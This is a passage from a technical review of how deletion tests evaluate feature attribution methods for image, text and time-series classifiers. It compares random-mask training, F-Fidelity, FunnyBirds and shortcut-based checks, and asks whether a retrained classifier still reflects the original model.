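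| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient, absolute | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanation methods that mask inputs are consistently the most faithful. These methods lead by a wide margin on SST-2, but on bAbI-2, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients are practically tied.

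The conclusion also needs a comparison with standard classifiers, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge they did not make. They considered the test invalid for standard classifiers because masked inputs would be out-of-distribution. Their reasoning is consistent, but without the comparison we can't tell from their results whether the training made leave-one-out more faithful.

A simpler explanation for its lead is that leave-one-out performs the same operation as the test, on one word at a time, and beam search optimises the order of masking for the test. Such methods should have an advantage even if the classifier's responses to masks are arbitrary, because they are based on those same responses. The results of Hase and colleagues support this, since the best search methods already led on sufficiency with standard classifiers.

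As a partial substitute, Madsen and colleagues compare their scores with those from Recursive ROAR, expressing both as a percentage of the area that a perfect absolute attribution would achieve. On SST-2, the score rose from 32.9% to 45.3% for absolute Integrated Gradients and from 26.1% to 40.4% for the plain gradient. On bAbI-2, it rose from 42.0% to 98.3% for absolute Integrated Gradients and from 57.8% to 96.3% for the plain gradient. They suggest that the training makes classifiers more robust, and that gradients are more faithful for robust networks, as earlier work in computer vision found. But the two sets of scores come from different tests as well as different classifiers, and Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect.

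### Signed and absolute attributions

The largest change in rankings concerns the sign of the attribution. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with a recipe that removes both single pixels and small squares:

1. Select half of the training batches at random.
2. For each selected batch, draw a rate between 0 and 30 per cent and set individual pixels to zero at that rate.
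3. At randomly chosen pixels, start a square with sides of 1 to 10 pixels and set it to zero as well. The chance of starting a square at any pixel is 1 per cent.

These settings apply to ImageNet and Food 101. For CIFAR-10, the squares have sides of at most 3 pixels but are ten times as likely to start at any pixel, and the highest rate for single pixels is 25 per cent. Allowing for overlaps, the recipe removes at most about half of a picture, so tests that delete much more are still out-of-distribution. Accuracy on intact pictures fell from 76.2 to 74.7 per cent on ImageNet, from 83.5 to 81.5 on Food 101 and from 93.0 to 92.7 on CIFAR-10. Hesse and colleagues lost less accuracy with their single missing patch.

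Brocki and Chung score an attribution by deleting pixels in two orders, from the most important to the least and the reverse. They record the logit, which is the classifier's raw output for the class before conversion to a probability. A good attribution should make the logit fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves. Here are the scores for Food 101:

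| Attribution | Standard | Mask-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, absolute | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Signed Integrated Gradients scored about half as much as the absolute version with the standard classifier, but more than twice as much with the mask-trained one. The pattern was similar on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the signed version rose from 14.0 to 59.6 and the absolute version from 21.9 to 34.9.

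A signed attribution ranks evidence against the class lowest, so deleting pixels from the bottom of the ranking up should raise the class's logit at first. The logit did rise with the mask-trained classifiers, but with the standard ones it fell immediately, whichever pixels were deleted. Brocki and Chung think the disturbance from deleting pixels outweighed the benefit of removing counter-evidence. Random erasing, an older form of training that blanks out one rectangle per picture, did not produce the rise, so it probably matters that the training masks resemble those in the test.

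But the score also favours signed attributions by design. Suppose that four features contribute 3, 1, 0 and −2 to the logit, which is their sum, 2. Both the signed and the absolute attribution are based on these correct values. Deleting the features one at a time gives these logits:

| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signed, most important first | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
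| signed, least important first | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| absolute, most important first | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| absolute, least important first | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The gaps between the two curves add up to 16 for the signed attribution and 6 for the absolute one. The signed total is higher because the score measures how far deletion can push the logit in each direction. The absolute values are more useful to someone who wants to know which features have the largest effect in either direction. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about text, where signed attributions can cause the classifier to predict the opposite label. They leave readers to decide whether the comparison is fair.

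In some heat maps, positive and negative pixels alternate rapidly. Brocki and Chung found that masking the negative pixels raised the logit in mask-trained classifiers, so the signs seem to reflect something real about those classifiers. Other researchers have treated the alternation as a fault in the attribution methods. It is harder to tell whether the signs are also meaningful for standard classifiers, because their logits fall after almost any deletion.

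### Training or the amount deleted?

Hesse and colleagues also found that signed attributions beat absolute ones among the better methods in their test. They considered a different cause, the amount deleted since the attribution was computed. An attribution describes the classifier's behaviour near the original picture, so after a test has deleted most of the picture, a pixel that counted against the class may no longer do so.

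They checked this with the standard ResNet-50, using a test that gradually deletes the picture. When they computed the attribution once, from the intact picture, the absolute versions did better. When they recomputed it after every deletion, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved and became the best methods. Both cases used the same classifier, which had no random-mask training, so signed attributions can do better without it.

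The amount deleted cannot be the whole explanation either. Brocki and Chung computed each attribution once and then deleted pixels in increasing numbers, which by that account should favour absolute values. With the mask-trained classifiers, signed attributions still won easily. Taken together, the results look like this:

| Classifier | Attribution computed once | Attribution recomputed after each deletion |
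|---|---|---|
| standard | absolute usually better (images) | signed better (images) |
| mask-trained | signed better (images) | signed usually better (text) |

The text results in the last cell come from Madsen and colleagues, and gradient times input was an exception on both of their datasets in the table above. Absolute attributions seem to do better only when the classifier is standard and the attribution is out of date. Perhaps random-mask training makes the classifier's response to deletion more regular, so an attribution stays accurate for longer. But the cells come from different networks, scores and kinds of data. Testing all four combinations on one network would be a better test and wouldn't take many resources.

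Two tests can give conflicting results for the same method even when both use mask-trained image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made attributions worse, whereas Brocki and Chung found that signed SmoothGrad was among the best methods on all three of their datasets. Both groups used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, but one deleted a single large patch and the other deleted pixels. Random-mask training removes one source of conflict between test results, but the size of the deleted pieces still affects the results.

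Brocki and Chung's results also contradict those of ROAR, where the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking. In their test, all three beat the random ranking. They suspect that ROAR measures how much information is left for a new classifier to learn from, rather than how much the original classifier used. Their Food 101 results support this, because the three methods beat the random ranking there even without random-mask training. The difference from ROAR therefore seems to come from not retraining for each ranking, rather than from training with masks.

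### Comparing scores from different classifiers

Every comparison between standard and mask-trained classifiers uses scores from two different models. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that such comparisons are unreliable. For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks, they replaced words with an unknown-word token, in the order given by Integrated Gradients, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 per cent minus the average percentage of words they had to mask. If the class never changes, the input gets the worst possible score.

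| Task | Model | F1 score on intact text | Fidelity | Inputs whose class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa are about equally good at spotting toxic comments, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high as RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues found that masking changed RoBERTa's internal representations of these comments less than BERT's, which may be why RoBERTa's predictions rarely changed.

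About 91 per cent of the comments are inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore result from reasonable predictions. An ideal mask-trained classifier would also keep classifying most of these comments as inoffensive, because $p(y \mid x_S)$ remains high for the common class even when few words are visible. Its fidelity score would be poor however good the attribution was.

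Crothers and colleagues also show that a classifier's confidence can recover as masking continues. One SST-2 review contains the phrase "beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers the probability of a positive review from 99.1 to 71.7 per cent. Continuing until only the word "words" is left raises it back to 94.8 per cent. Such recoveries affect any score averaged over several levels of deletion, and they differ between models.

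Random-mask training should make these responses less arbitrary. Two ideal mask-trained classifiers for the same data would give the same outputs on every masked input, so their scores for the same ranking would be equal. Real classifiers would still differ in calibration, which is how well their probabilities match their accuracy. Suppose one classifier's log-odds are always double another's. If a deletion lowers the less confident classifier's log-odds from 2 to 1, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and comprehensiveness is 0.15. The same deletion lowers the more confident classifier's log-odds from 4 to 2, so its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and comprehensiveness is only 0.10. Both classifiers would still rank deletions in the same order.

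Measuring the drop in log-odds would not solve this, because the drops would be 1 and 2. Hase and colleagues tried log-odds with mask-trained classifiers on two tasks and saw no notable change in how three explanation methods compared. That result is reassuring for comparisons within a classifier, but it gives no evidence about comparisons between classifiers.

The rank correlation that Hesse and colleagues use solves the calibration problem, because doubling every drop doesn't change the order of the drops, so they use it to compare models as well as methods. Attributions scored better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and worse on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores also fell as ResNets got deeper. On ResNet-50, the best method that works with any network scored 0.25. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, scored 0.797.

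The correlation depends only on the order of the patches, so if one patch matters a great deal and the other 15 hardly at all, the order of those 15 still largely determines the score. A high score also partly reflects the model's design, because a single number per patch is a better summary of a network that adds up local evidence than of one in which each patch's effect depends on the others. That may well be useful to someone choosing between models, but a poor score on ResNet-50 doesn't mean that the method made a mistake another method could avoid.

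Crothers and colleagues still consider deletion tests meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. For mask-trained classifiers, the method rankings are therefore easier to interpret than the change in scores.

### Do explanations vary less between random seeds?

Hase and colleagues' argument for random-mask training implies that it should make explanations vary less between random seeds. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly equivalent text classifiers with different initial weights had different explanations and very different deletion scores.

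Hase and colleagues could have checked this, since they trained ten seeds of each kind of classifier, but they don't report the comparison. Their confidence intervals provide a hint. For comprehensiveness, the interval is narrower with mask-trained classifiers in 39 of 40 cases (eight methods on five tasks). On MultiRC, for example, the interval for Parallel Local Search shrinks from ±5.44 points to ±2.19. For sufficiency, it is narrower in only 23 of 40 cases.

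This is weak evidence. The intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between test inputs, and scores closer to zero often vary less anyway. The intervals are also for averages over 500 inputs, so two classifiers could have the same average score and still give different explanations for most inputs.

Hesse and colleagues compared the rankings of attribution methods across seeds and found correlations of 0.996 or more. But every run started from the same kind of pre-trained network, so the seed could affect only the fine-tuning. They didn't run the same check with standard training. Also, a stable ranking of methods doesn't mean that the explanations of individual pictures are stable.

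A direct test would be to train several standard and several mask-trained classifiers from different seeds and compare their attributions on the same inputs. If the argument is right, attributions should agree more among the mask-trained classifiers than among the standard ones, especially for methods such as LIME and leave-one-out, which compute their scores from masked inputs. If agreement rose just as much for plain gradients, the more likely explanation would be that the training had made the classifiers themselves more alike.

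## Do the tests find the right answer when it is known?

Random-mask training changes the rankings of attribution methods, but the new ranking is not necessarily better. To check, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation should rank higher. They can create these by deliberately corrupting an explanation or by planting the evidence in the data.

### An explanation with added noise

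In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) start from one attribution, such as a heat map from Grad-CAM (a class activation method), and make five more versions with increasing proportions of random noise, usually from 20 to 100 per cent. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they know the correct order of the six versions.

Zheng and colleagues then check whether a deletion test recovers this order. Their two scores resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency but use accuracy instead of probabilities. The fall in accuracy after deleting the top-ranked features should shrink as the noise rises, so its ideal rank correlation with the noise is −1. The fall after keeping only those features should grow, so its ideal correlation is 1. They vary the size of the explanation from 5 to 95 per cent of the input and combine the results into one score per version.

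They compare four tests. The first is plain deletion with a standard classifier and the second is ROAR, which retrains on the deleted inputs. The third, R-Fidelity, comes from earlier work on networks that classify graphs. It deletes only a random share of the top-ranked features and averages over many draws, which keeps the input closer to normal without any extra training. F-Fidelity, their own test, adds random-mask training:

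1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on inputs from which up to a share $\beta$ of the features has been removed at random.
2. Rank the features of a test input by attribution and take the top $s$.
3. Delete a random share $\alpha$ of these, but never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole input.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random draws (50 by default) and average the results.

If the input has $n$ features, the share deleted from the top $s$ is

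$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

The same cap applies when the test deletes low-ranked features. By default, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A picture from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 1,024 pixels, so the test never deletes more than 102 of them. It deletes 50 pixels for an explanation of 100 pixels, and 102 rather than 256 for an explanation of 512. The number of deleted pixels therefore stays within the range seen in training, although the attribution still influences which pixels are deleted.

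The table shows some of the correlations. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, PAM contains sensor recordings of human activities, and Boiler contains recordings for detecting mechanical faults. LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM.

| Explanation, data and classifier | Ideal | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100, ResNet | −1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
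| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100, ResNet | −1 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100, ResNet | −1 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | −1 | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, PAM, convolutional network | −1 | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, Boiler, LSTM | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

In the first row, ROAR puts the six versions in almost exactly the wrong order and rates the noisiest explanation best. Plain deletion is nearly as bad. F-Fidelity gets the direction right but makes mistakes. For example, a test would get a correlation of −0.60 if it put the cleanest version fourth and swapped the two noisiest.

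### Where the improvement comes from

R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in most cases. For images and time series, Zheng and colleagues report 11 combinations of data, classifier and explanation, each with two correlations against the known order. To two decimal places, the correlation is perfect in 10 of these 22 comparisons for plain deletion and in 19 for R-Fidelity. F-Fidelity is perfect in the same 19 and does better than R-Fidelity in the other three, which are in the first, second and last rows of the table. Deleting fewer features and drawing them at random is therefore enough to get most of the improvement over plain deletion, without training the classifier on masks.

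Even in the three remaining cases, the training may not explain the whole difference. F-Fidelity also differs from R-Fidelity in the cap, and Zheng and colleagues ran R-Fidelity with its own default settings. They tested fine-tuning separately by combining it with plain deletion for SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100. The combination did clearly better than plain deletion alone but worse than F-Fidelity. But R-Fidelity already gets a perfect score in that case, so the training could add little. Running the cap without fine-tuning on the Grad-CAM and Boiler cases would be more informative.

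Accuracy figures are better evidence that the training matters for Grad-CAM. When Zheng and colleagues deleted a random 10 per cent of the pixels, the standard ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent, while the fine-tuned copy's fell only from 73.1 to 73.0. The remaining pixels were enough for the copy, so almost all of the standard network's loss was due to the look of the gaps.

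Plain deletion may rank the Grad-CAM versions backwards because the standard network performs very badly on images with scattered gaps. A clean Grad-CAM map is smooth, so deleting its top pixels removes a compact region. Adding noise to the map scatters the deletions over the whole picture, so the noisier explanation causes the larger fall in accuracy. A compact region is also easier to recognise than scattered dots, which helps when the test keeps the top-ranked pixels instead, and plain deletion does order the versions correctly in that case. A compact hole can also reveal the class, which may be why ROAR does even worse.

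SmoothGrad-Squared also fits this account, since its maps are usually grainy already and noise changes the shape of the gaps less. Tiny ImageNet fits less well. There, plain deletion's correlation reached −0.97 with Grad-CAM, but averaged only −0.42 across the individual explanation sizes.

The cap has a drawback. If the fine-tuned network loses only a tenth of a point when a random tenth of the pixels is missing, the test can't easily distinguish a poor explanation from a slightly better one. A higher cap would let the test remove more information, but the classifier would need training on heavier masks.

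On text, plain deletion already worked well, scoring −1.00 with an LSTM and −0.94 with a small transformer on noisy versions of Integrated Gradients for SST-2. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models cope well with missing words, and recommend checking a classifier's accuracy on masked inputs before deciding whether it needs F-Fidelity. But their transformer's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 73.3 per cent when 10 per cent of the words were masked, while the fine-tuned copy still reached 78.9. Unfamiliar inputs therefore again caused much of the loss, yet plain deletion still recovered the order almost perfectly, perhaps because noisy explanations are easy to put in order.

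### Noise and real attribution methods

The noise check is good at exposing bad tests, because a test that rates a noisy copy above the original has a serious fault. Passing the check is weaker evidence that a test is sound, because the six versions all come from one method and share its biases.

Brocki and Chung's score shows the problem, because it favours signed attributions over absolute ones by design. Adding noise to either kind of attribution would normally lower that attribution's score, so the test could pass the noise check with both kinds and still be biased. Similarly, a test biased towards smooth heat maps could correctly order noisy copies of Grad-CAM and noisy copies of the gradient, yet rank the two methods in the wrong order.

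The check also assumes that the original explanation is good. If an attribution ranked the features in reverse order of importance, noise would improve it. Zheng and colleagues start with established methods, so this is unlikely to be a general problem, but some explanations may be poor for particular pictures.

Zheng and colleagues also used F-Fidelity to compare two real methods, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Grad-CAM scored higher on both datasets. Deleting its top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy by 0.229 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.112 on ImageNet, compared with 0.202 and 0.067 for the gradient. Zheng and colleagues expected this result because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused. But focus only describes how the maps look, and nobody knows which method ranks the pixels more accurately. For ImageNet, the researchers also fine-tuned the network on the same 5,000 pictures from which they drew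 the test pictures, so the ImageNet figures apply only to that set.

### How many features matter?

Testers usually have to guess how many features to remove. Zheng and colleagues use a different known answer to check whether F-Fidelity can find the size of an explanation. In their pictures of coloured digits, the important pixels are those of the digit, which they scaled to fill between 10 and 25 per cent of the picture.

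Take a picture of 1,000 pixels, 100 of which belong to the digit, and an attribution that ranks all the digit's pixels first. With the default settings, the numbers of deleted pixels are as follows:

| Size of explanation | Pixels deleted | Digit pixels among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 100 (capped) | 25 |

The loss of digit pixels rises until the explanation is as large as the digit, stays level until the cap applies, and then falls. The score should follow the same pattern, so its first bend shows the digit's size. Zheng and colleagues prove the rise and the fall for an ideal case, in which the attribution ranks the pixels correctly and the fine-tuned classifier gives the true class probabilities for any permitted deletion. In their experiments the curves bent more gradually, but the digit's size was still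 visible. The method needs a good attribution to begin with.

### Birds with missing parts

Putting known evidence into images gives more control than adding noise. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn from 26 hand-designed parts. To delete a beak, the computer renders the same scene without it, so there is no black patch or other filler.

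The training pictures include birds with missing parts. Such a bird may fit several species, so the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all of the remaining parts. For example, fifty species share nine types of tail, so a bird with only its tail left fits five or six species on average. If all species are equally common, this target is exactly $p(y \mid x_S)$. The designers can calculate it here, whereas in other recipes the network has to learn it from many examples.

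FunnyBirds provides two kinds of right answer. The first comes from the design of the data. The designers know which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each species, and they check how much of such a set an explanation includes. If the beak and tail are sufficient and the explanation includes the beak and feet, it gets half marks. An explanation that included all five parts would always get full marks, so a separate score penalises explanations for including parts whose removal hardly changes the output.

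The second comes from the classifier. The tester removes one part at a time, records how much the output for the correct class falls, and compares the ranking of the parts by these falls with their ranking by attribution. Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks for this measure, because it treats the model as if it processed each part separately.

The two answers can differ. Suppose that a species can be identified from its beak and tail, or equally well from its wings and feet, and that a classifier uses only the beak and tail. An explanation that names the wings and feet gets a perfect score on the first measure, which accepts any sufficient set. Removing the parts one by one would show that the explanation is wrong, because the output would not change when the wings or feet were removed. But if a classifier has learned to use either pair, its output might barely change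 when any single part is removed, and the second measure would then have little difference between parts to rank.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, the network that adds up evidence from small regions, had the best overall score, and Integrated Gradients did best on average among methods that work with any network. Explanations of VGG-16 were better than those of ResNet-50. The team's later test on ImageNet gave similar results on all three points, which suggests that the findings aren't limited to cartoon birds. However, the order of some methods changed from one network to another.

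All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by measured effect, though they were better at finding which parts mattered. The networks had seen birds with missing parts in training, so out-of-distribution inputs are an unlikely cause. Either the attributions are wrong about relative importance, or one number per part is too simple a summary of the network. Random-mask training can make a deletion test fairer, but explanations may still score poorly on it.

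In a comparison of test designs, Hesse and colleagues say that FunnyBirds uses familiar inputs, avoids mask leakage and allows fair comparisons between models. The only weakness they list is that it does not work on natural images.

### Planted evidence in time series

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) train each network with a random level of perturbation in every batch and use the same kind of perturbation in the deletion test. Their artificial data contains known informative features, and a network must combine at least two of them to find the class. They apply six attribution methods to three types of network, using this data and two practical datasets, one of which contains heart recordings.

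Turbé and colleagues score the attributions by deletion, starting from the most relevant time steps and then, separately, from the least relevant, because a good method should find both the steps that matter to the network and the steps that don't. They know where the planted features are, but decided against scoring each attribution by how well it marks them. Earlier benchmarks that did so had assumed that the model uses all the planted information and nothing else, but a model may need only part of it and may also use something outside it.

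*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* shows how much deletion scores can disagree with scores based on a known answer. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made series of 150 time steps from random noise and added a pattern, such as a wave or a jump in level, to a window covering 20 or 40 per cent of each series. The two classes differed in the height or the length of the pattern. The team trained standard classifiers, most of which were more than 90 per cent accurate, and scored attributions both by how well they marked the window and by deletion.

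The correlation between the location and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In a comparison of the attributions for the two classes, the location score favoured the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the deletion score favoured the other class in six.

The models were not trained on randomly masked inputs, so unfamiliar inputs may account for some of this disagreement. But one of the two fillers was noise with the same distribution as the background, which is a milder change than blacking out part of a photograph. Baer and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may also arise because a model uses only the points where the pattern starts or stops. Mask training would not remove this cause.

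A network could recognise a jump in level that lasts 30 steps from the two steps at its edges. An attribution that marks only those two steps describes the network faithfully but finds just 7 per cent of the window. An attribution that marks all 30 steps gets a perfect score for location, although 28 of them made no difference to the network. In this case, a deletion test that ranked the first attribution higher would be correct, and the "known answer" would be wrong about which steps the network used.

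The planted window is a known fact about the data, whereas a deletion test is meant to measure reliance, which is how much a particular trained model depends on a feature. An accurate model must use some of the evidence, but when several parts of it are each sufficient, high accuracy doesn't show which part the model uses.

### Shortcuts that the model is known to use

Some recent studies close this gap by planting a shortcut and checking from the model's behaviour that the model has learned it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data for the wrong reason, like the snow behind the huskies. If a classifier fails when the shortcut is absent or misleading, it must have relied on the shortcut. This check doesn't require attribution or deletion.

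*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a shortcut to the training pictures at four rates. As the rate rises, accuracy on clean pictures falls, which shows that the classifier is using the real content less. A good attribution method should then give the real content less weight. The correlation between clean accuracy and the attributions from the paper's proposed method was 0.85 on celebrity faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three versions of a competing method tracked the change reliably on both datasets.

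*HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, allows a finer check. The label depends on the superstructure, the part of the ship above the deck, but in training the hull has a 90 per cent correlation with the label. The study compares ordinary training with methods that reduce the use of shortcuts to different degrees. It measures each classifier's reliance on the hull by replacing the hull with one from another ship, which leaves no gap in the picture. It then compares this reliance with accuracy on the group of pictures the classifier handles worst. The more a classifier reacted to the swap, the lower this accuracy was, with a correlation between −0.96 and −0.92.

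Two further checks in *HullProbe* would be useful for any deletion test. One used a watermark too small for the classifier to learn, so reliance on it should be zero, and the measured value was close to zero. The other used strong, medium and weak shortcuts in pictures of cars, which produced values of 0.82, 0.30 and 0.05. The paper claims only that the measure ranks known levels of reliance correctly, not that it gives the true answer for natural pictures, where the cues are messier.

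The same approach could show whether random-mask training makes deletion tests more accurate. Researchers would plant shortcuts of different strengths, train a standard and a mask-trained classifier on the same pictures, and see which deletion test gives better scores to attributions that match the classifier's known reliance on the shortcut. They would have to measure that reliance separately for each classifier, because mask training could increase or decrease it. Masks that hide the hull encourage the network to learn from the superstructure, and vice versa.

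## Is the retrained classifier still the one being explained?

Random-mask training changes a classifier's weights, so it may also change which features the classifier relies on. The results of a deletion test on a mask-trained classifier apply to that classifier. Whether those results are what the tester needs depends on which classifier people use.

### Which classifier the test runs on

The simplest arrangement is to deploy the mask-trained classifier itself, as Hase and colleagues propose, so that the same model is used for the predictions, the attributions and the tests on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues require this. They argue that a valid test must measure the explanation of one specific model, without a proxy, and that there is a dangerous potential for discrepancies if the analysed model differs from the deployed one.

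Another option is to fine-tune a copy of an existing classifier and study the copy. Hesse and colleagues compute both the attributions and the drops in output from the fine-tuned copy, so their scores are valid for the copy. But most people who use ResNet-50 use the original, and the conclusions apply to it only if the two networks work the same way. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour.

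The third arrangement is a surrogate evaluator such as EVAL-X, a separate network that learns from the labels. For F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the classifier. This copy stays closer to the original, but the attribution still comes from one network while the response to deletion is measured on another.

| Approach | Attribution describes | Deletion test runs on | Classifier in use |
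|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues | mask-trained classifier | the same classifier | the same classifier |
| Hesse and colleagues | fine-tuned copy | the same copy | the original, unless the copy replaces it |
| F-Fidelity | original | fine-tuned copy | original |
| EVAL-X | original | separate evaluator | original |

Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X's scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that does the task. The same objection applies to F-Fidelity, and to Hesse and colleagues' copy if someone uses it to draw conclusions about the original model.

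Hase and colleagues' remedy also produces a different model from the one standard training would have built. They avoid the objection only because they recommend using the new model from the start and don't claim to explain the standard one.

### A classifier with a backup

An extreme example shows how much can go wrong when the original classifier stays in use. Suppose a classifier has to tell huskies from wolves, which are equally common. In the data, every husky stands on snow and no wolf does, so the background alone identifies the class perfectly, as does the animal alone. The original classifier uses only the background. Suppose also that it outputs 0.5 when the background is masked, although standard training doesn't guarantee such a sensible response.

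Random-mask training gives this classifier a reason to change. When the background is missing, an output of 0.5 costs 0.69 in cross-entropy loss. The animal is still visible and always gives the right answer, so a classifier that learns to use it can reduce the loss to almost nothing. The ideal result is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of each class given the visible features. For a picture of a husky, the two classifiers give these probabilities of "husky":

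| Visible features | Original | Mask-trained |
|---|---|---|
| background and animal | 1 | 1 |
| background only | 1 | 1 |
| animal only | 0.5 | 1 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting the background halves the original classifier's probability but does not change the mask-trained classifier's. Suppose a tester wants to score two attributions of the original classifier, one that correctly ranks the background first and one that wrongly ranks the animal first.

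| Ranked first | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| background (correct) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A test on the original classifier gives the two attributions different scores on both measures, while a test on the mask-trained classifier gives them identical scores. A tester who looked only at how deleting the background affects the mask-trained classifier would conclude that the background hardly matters, even though the original classifier would label a husky on grass as a wolf.

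The mask-trained classifier here is exactly what the recipes are meant to produce, and it gives the same output as the original for every intact picture in the data. Comparing their accuracy, confidence or any other property of their outputs on these pictures will therefore show no difference. The two networks differ only on inputs that the data doesn't contain, such as pictures with the background missing.

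A deletion test of a standard classifier can therefore mislead whether it is run on the original or on a version retrained with masked inputs. The original may respond arbitrarily to masked inputs because its training didn't include them. The retrained version has learned to handle them, but it may have done so partly by learning to classify without a feature that the original relies on.

How much the retrained classifier differs from the original depends on the masks. Retraining encourages a classifier to use other features only if the masks sometimes hide the one it relies on. F-Fidelity removes at most a tenth of the pixels by default, and if these are scattered over a picture, most of a feature like snow would stay visible. Hesse and colleagues remove one of 16 patches, so only a feature small enough to fit in a patch can disappear completely. The methods for text often remove most of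 the words, which gives the classifier many chances to learn from whatever remains. Lighter masks should change the classifier less, but they also limit how much a deletion test can remove before its inputs are out-of-distribution again.

### Checks on intact images

Hesse and colleagues ran three checks to make sure that fine-tuning had not changed their networks much. The first measured the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned networks gave the target class, on the reasoning that a model using different features would have different confidence. The second compared the two networks' heat maps from Grad-CAM, which they chose because it is simple and less noisy than many other methods. For reference, they made the same comparisons between two unrelated networks.

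| Networks compared | Mean difference in output | Mean difference in Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original and fine-tuned | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, original and fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| original ResNet-50 and original VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

For the third check, Hesse and colleagues randomly picked channels from the last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern, and looked up the images that activated each channel most. The channels responded to more or less the same images before and after fine-tuning. The researchers take the results as a strong indication that the fine-tuned networks still use very similar features, apart from having learned to handle images with deleted patches.

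That exception is important because the test uses images with deleted patches. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points when the worst patch was missing. Some of this gain probably comes from the gap's appearance no longer disrupting the model's predictions, which is what the tester wants. Some may come from the model learning to use evidence elsewhere in the picture that the original model didn't use, and accuracy alone can't show how much each contributed.

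The output check would miss the husky classifier's new backup, because the backup doesn't change the outputs on intact pictures. It could also miss a larger change. Suppose the animal always identifies the class, the background does so 99 per cent of the time, and the original classifier relies on the background. A copy fine-tuned on the labels learns to rely on the animal instead, because that is more accurate. The two classifiers now use different features but disagree on only one picture in a hundred. Even if every output is 0 or 1, the mean difference is 0.01, about a fifth of the 0.049 that Hesse and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

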